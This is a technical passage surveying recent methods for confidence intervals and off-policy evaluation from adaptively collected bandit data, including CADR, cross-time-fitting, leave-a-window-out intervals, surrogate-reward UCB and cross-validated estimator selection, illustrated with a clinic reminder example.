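If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 in half the rounds and 10 in the other half, the weighted average has a standard error of 3.3/√T, compared with 7.2/√T for the unweighted average. Earlier rounds chose actions with different probabilities, so the method reweights those rounds to estimate the variance under the current probabilities. The estimator is called CADR, for contextual adaptive doubly robust.

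The reward model in CADR can be wrong, provided that it converges to some limit. Exploration must also shrink slowly enough that the smallest probability of any action falls no faster than 1/√t, and estimating the standard deviations requires an even slower decline.

Saco keeps the unweighted average and divides its error by the variation observed among the scores. This ratio is approximately normal in large samples, even if the variance does not converge. However, the theorem requires every scored unit's treatment probability to stay between fixed limits, such as 5 and 95 percent, and the analyst must fix the sample size in advance. Stopping when the result looks significant would invalidate the interval.

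Inference can also fail when the bandit's reward model is wrong. LinUCB, a common algorithm, fits a linear reward model and picks the action with the highest upper confidence limit. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) shows that if the true relationship is not linear, LinUCB's choices may never stabilise, which can invalidate later inference from the data.

### Leaving out the next fold

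Cross-time-fitting trains on some later data but leaves a gap after the test fold. Bibaut and colleagues adapted it from earlier work by Kallus and Uehara. They used four folds and trained the model for each fold on everything except that fold and the next. With 10,000 rounds split into consecutive folds, the training data are as follows.

| Rounds scored | Cross-time-fitting trains on | Sequential splitting trains on |
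|---|---|---|
| 1–2,500 | 5,001–10,000 | 0 to 2,499 earlier rounds |
| 2,501–5,000 | 1–2,500 and 7,501–10,000 | 2,500 to 4,999 earlier rounds |
| 5,001–7,500 | 1–5,000 | 5,000 to 7,499 earlier rounds |
| 7,501–10,000 | 1–7,500 | 7,500 to 9,999 earlier rounds |

Cross-time-fitting mainly helps the first half of the experiment, where sequential models are weakest. It needs four fits and is justified only if an outcome's influence on later data fades within the gap, a property called mixing. A bandit that abandons a reminder after a bad start may never return to it, so early outcomes can still affect the data thousands of rounds later.

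Bibaut and colleagues compared the two schemes on 57 public classification datasets from OpenML. Each class became an action, and the reward was normal with variance 1 and a mean of 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. A bandit ran for 10,000 rounds. After a short random start, it chose at random in round t with probability 0.01 × t^(−1/3) and otherwise took its preferred action. This is a severe test because the bandit makes only about seven random choices after the start. The four policies they evaluated were always choosing action 1, always choosing action 2, following a linear model, and following a tree model, with both models trained on separate data.

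The 95% intervals from CADR had better coverage than those from five other estimators, especially when the new policy differed from the bandit's or the reward model was poor. The unweighted average of the same scores came second. Cross-time-fitting led to the same conclusions as sequential splitting and cut the computing time on a 64-processor machine from 22 hours 23 minutes to 1 hour 26 minutes.

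This is weaker evidence for cross-time-fitting than it may seem. The comparison shows which estimator did better under each scheme, not whether the two schemes had the same coverage. With 64 runs per setting, the standard error of a measured coverage near 95 percent is about 2.7 percentage points. The paper also reports no interval widths, so it does not show whether the extra training data narrowed the intervals. Sequential splitting does not depend on mixing, so it is the safer default when there is enough compute for the fits.

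### Prediction intervals for time series

The same kind of gap fixes the jackknife for time series. *Leave a Window Out* (Jiang, Barber and colleagues, 2026) simulates a sequence of random vectors, each the sum of two independent shocks, one shared with the previous vector and the other with the next. The task is to predict the next vector from the current one.

Suppose the model averages the outcomes of the two most similar past cases. In high dimensions, the most similar cases are the immediate neighbours in time, because they share a shock with the current vector. When the jackknife leaves out a case in the middle of the series, both neighbours remain in the training data, and each neighbour's outcome contains one of the two shocks to be predicted. The prediction error then has a variance of 1 per component. For the real forecast, the later neighbour does not exist yet, and the variance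 is 2. The jackknife therefore measures error on predictions that are easier than the real forecast, and its coverage falls towards zero as the vectors get longer.

The leave-a-window-out method changes only the training sets:

1. For each case k, train a model without cases k to k + τ, where τ is the window length.
2. Record that model's miss on case k.
3. Train a final model on all n cases and report its prediction ± the 1 − α quantile of the n misses.

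Removing the window keeps the later neighbour out of the training data, so the errors on the held-out points resemble the real forecast error. The method takes about as much computation as the jackknife, which is the special case τ = 0. Jiang and colleagues suggest a window at least as long as the dependence in the data.

The experiments used 200 cases, a window of 5 and 90% target coverage. With vectors of 50 components, the method had coverage close to 90% for all five learners, in 500 trials each. The jackknife's coverage fell below the target with several learners, especially ridge regression, nearest neighbours and kernel regression. Split conformal prediction with a half split also had nearly correct coverage, but its regions were significantly larger.

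They then forecast hourly road traffic from 100 cases and solar power from 300, with a window of 20. The jackknife did worst on the solar data with nearest neighbours, where its coverage was well below the 90 percent target. Leaving out a window brought coverage close to the target. On both datasets, the intervals were often narrower than those from split conformal prediction.

The finite-sample guarantee is much weaker than these results. For the two-neighbour model in the simulation, the proven coverage is at least

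1 − α − 2√(2(τ + 1)/n) − (τ + 1)/n,

which is only 38 percent for 200 cases and a window of 5. It reaches about 88 percent at 100,000 cases. The guarantees also assume a stable learner and dependence that fades over time, so they do not cover a bandit that has settled on one action.

### Rewards predicted by a pre-trained model

If a model was trained on other data before the experiment, no rounds need to be held out to train it. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses predictions from such a model while the bandit is running. Its method, MLA-UCB, is for bandits without contexts and builds on the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which always chooses the action with the highest upper confidence limit for its average reward.

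For each action, the clinic has n observed rewards with a prediction for each, and N further predictions for patients who have not received the reminder. The estimated average reward is

average reward − λ × (average prediction for the n patients − average prediction for the N patients).

Suppose 60 percent of 50 patients attended after a reminder. The model's predictions average 0.70 for these patients and 0.66 for 1,000 others, so the 50 were slightly more likely to attend than usual. Multiplying the 0.04 difference by λ = 0.48 and subtracting the result from 0.60 lowers the estimate to 0.58. Adding 0.2 to every prediction would not change the estimate, because the constant cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

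The weight λ is the slope from regressing rewards on predictions, multiplied by N/(n + N). If ρ is the correlation between rewards and predictions and σ² the reward's variance, the variance of the estimate is approximately

σ² × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/(n + N)].

For n = 50, N = 1,000 and ρ² = 0.5, this variance is 48 percent lower than without predictions, which is equivalent to observing about 95 rewards instead of 50.

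The algorithm computes λ from the same rewards that it corrects. For normally distributed rewards and predictions, Ji, Pan and colleagues derived the exact distribution of the estimate, so the confidence limit accounts for this reuse. Adaptive choice is less of a problem here than in the example with two reminders, because each action has its own sequence of independent rewards and the bandit decides only how many of them to reveal. The proof controls the confidence limits at every possible count, using a stricter error rate in later rounds.

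If an inferior action is worse by Δ on average, it adds approximately

2Δ × log T / log(1 + Δ²/[σ²(1 − ρ²)])

to the regret over T rounds. The result requires N to be at least of order (log T)^(4/3) for every inferior action, and a matching lower bound shows that no reasonable algorithm can do better for large T. With Δ = 0.5, σ = 1 and ρ² = 0.5, the predictions reduce this regret by 45 percent. If they are uninformative, the leading term is the same as for the best algorithm without predictions.

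For a million rounds, (log T)^(4/3) is about 33, but constants matter in practice. In simulations with five actions and 1,000 rounds, regret levelled off once there were about 1,000 offline predictions per action. The average prediction was lowest for the best action, so ranking actions by their predictions would have put the best one last. MLA-UCB still beat ordinary UCB whenever N was at least 500 and ρ² was above 0.1. A linear model with almost no predictive power (ρ² = 0.002) left regret about the same.

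Two applications used real data, with 1,000 repetitions each. In the first, the bandit chose among GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to answer exam questions, and the surrogate reward was whether the open model Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly. In the second, it chose among 20 videos to maximise the share of a video that users watched, and the predictions came from a model trained on other videos. The average ρ² was 0.146 in the first application and 0.073 in the second, and regret fell roughly in proportion. These gains are modest, but the predictions were easy to obtain.

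Attendance is either 0 or 1, so the theory for normal rewards does not apply directly to the clinic. Ji, Pan and colleagues have a version for other distributions in which each round assigns one action to a whole batch of people. Its proof requires each batch to have at least 8 × (log T)⁴ people, where T is the number of rounds. For 1,000 rounds, that is more than 18,000 people per batch. The method still reduced regret in simulations with batches of 100.

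The offline and online patients must also come from the same population. If last year's patients had predictions 0.04 higher on average, a weight of 0.48 would bias the estimate by about 0.02, and more data would not remove the bias.

### Confidence intervals that use the predictions

Lower regret does not by itself give the clinic a confidence interval at the end. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Inference with Pretrained AI Models for Contextual Bandits* (2026) provides one by combining the bandit's observed rewards, unlabelled cases and a pre-trained model's predictions in a single estimating equation. The data determine how much weight the predictions get. In large samples, the estimate's variance is never higher than with the observed rewards alone, and is lower if the predictions are informative. The interval is valid under mild conditions on how the bandit collected the data. The guarantee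 does not cover small samples, where an imprecisely estimated weight can add noise.

When the labelled and unlabelled data are independent, the variance of a prediction-powered estimate is the sum of two terms. If the bandit also used the unlabelled sample to choose its actions, the human corrections and the average prediction are dependent, so the interval must also include their covariance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) studies this case for rankings of language models, where a policy uses model-generated judgements to decide which answers people should compare. Estimating the prediction weights from the same observations has a negligible effect in large samples.

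### Choosing an estimator by cross-validation

Estimating a new policy's value from logged data is called off-policy evaluation. The analyst can average the model's predictions, weight the observed rewards by inverse probabilities, or combine the two as in the score above. Averaging predictions has low variance but can be badly biased, while weighting rewards is unbiased but noisy. Cross-validation normally picks the method with the lowest held-out loss, but here the held-out data don't contain the policy's true value to compare the estimates with.

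Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025), in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, use an unbiased estimate from held-out rounds in place of the true value. For each candidate estimator, the procedure is:

1. Estimate the variance of the candidate and of the unbiased estimator, called the validator.
2. Randomly split the rounds between them in proportion to these variances. If the validator's variance is four times the candidate's, it gets 800 of 1,000 rounds.
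3. Compute both estimates on their own rounds and record the squared difference.
4. Repeat for ten random splits. Add the standard deviation of the ten squared differences to their average.
5. Choose the candidate with the lowest total and apply it to all the rounds.

Noise in the validator raises the expected squared difference equally for every candidate, so it does not favour any of them. The split, however, favours candidates with low variance. If a candidate has variance v when computed on all the rounds, the expected squared difference includes its squared bias plus 2v, whereas its true mean squared error is its squared bias plus v. Step 4 adds a further penalty for unstable results.

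Cief and colleagues converted nine classification datasets into bandit problems and averaged the results over 500 runs. When choosing among the three estimators, their method avoided the worst one and had a lower average error than two earlier selection methods. It also worked when the combined score was the validator but not the best estimator. They then tuned seven other estimators in 90 settings, with datasets of 107 to 10,000 cases. Cross-validation often matched tuning rules designed for a single estimator. When used both to choose an estimator and to tune it, cross-validation had about a tenth of the mean squared error of PAS-IF, the method from *Policy-Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022).

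Random splits are safe in these experiments because a single fixed policy collected all the data, so the rounds are independent. PAS-IF's random three-fold cross-fitting of the reward model relies on the same fact. An analyst can use either method within one epoch of a bandit that updates its rule only between epochs. A random split across epochs would cause the same leak as in the example with two reminders, and the validator's rounds would no longer be independent of the candidate's.
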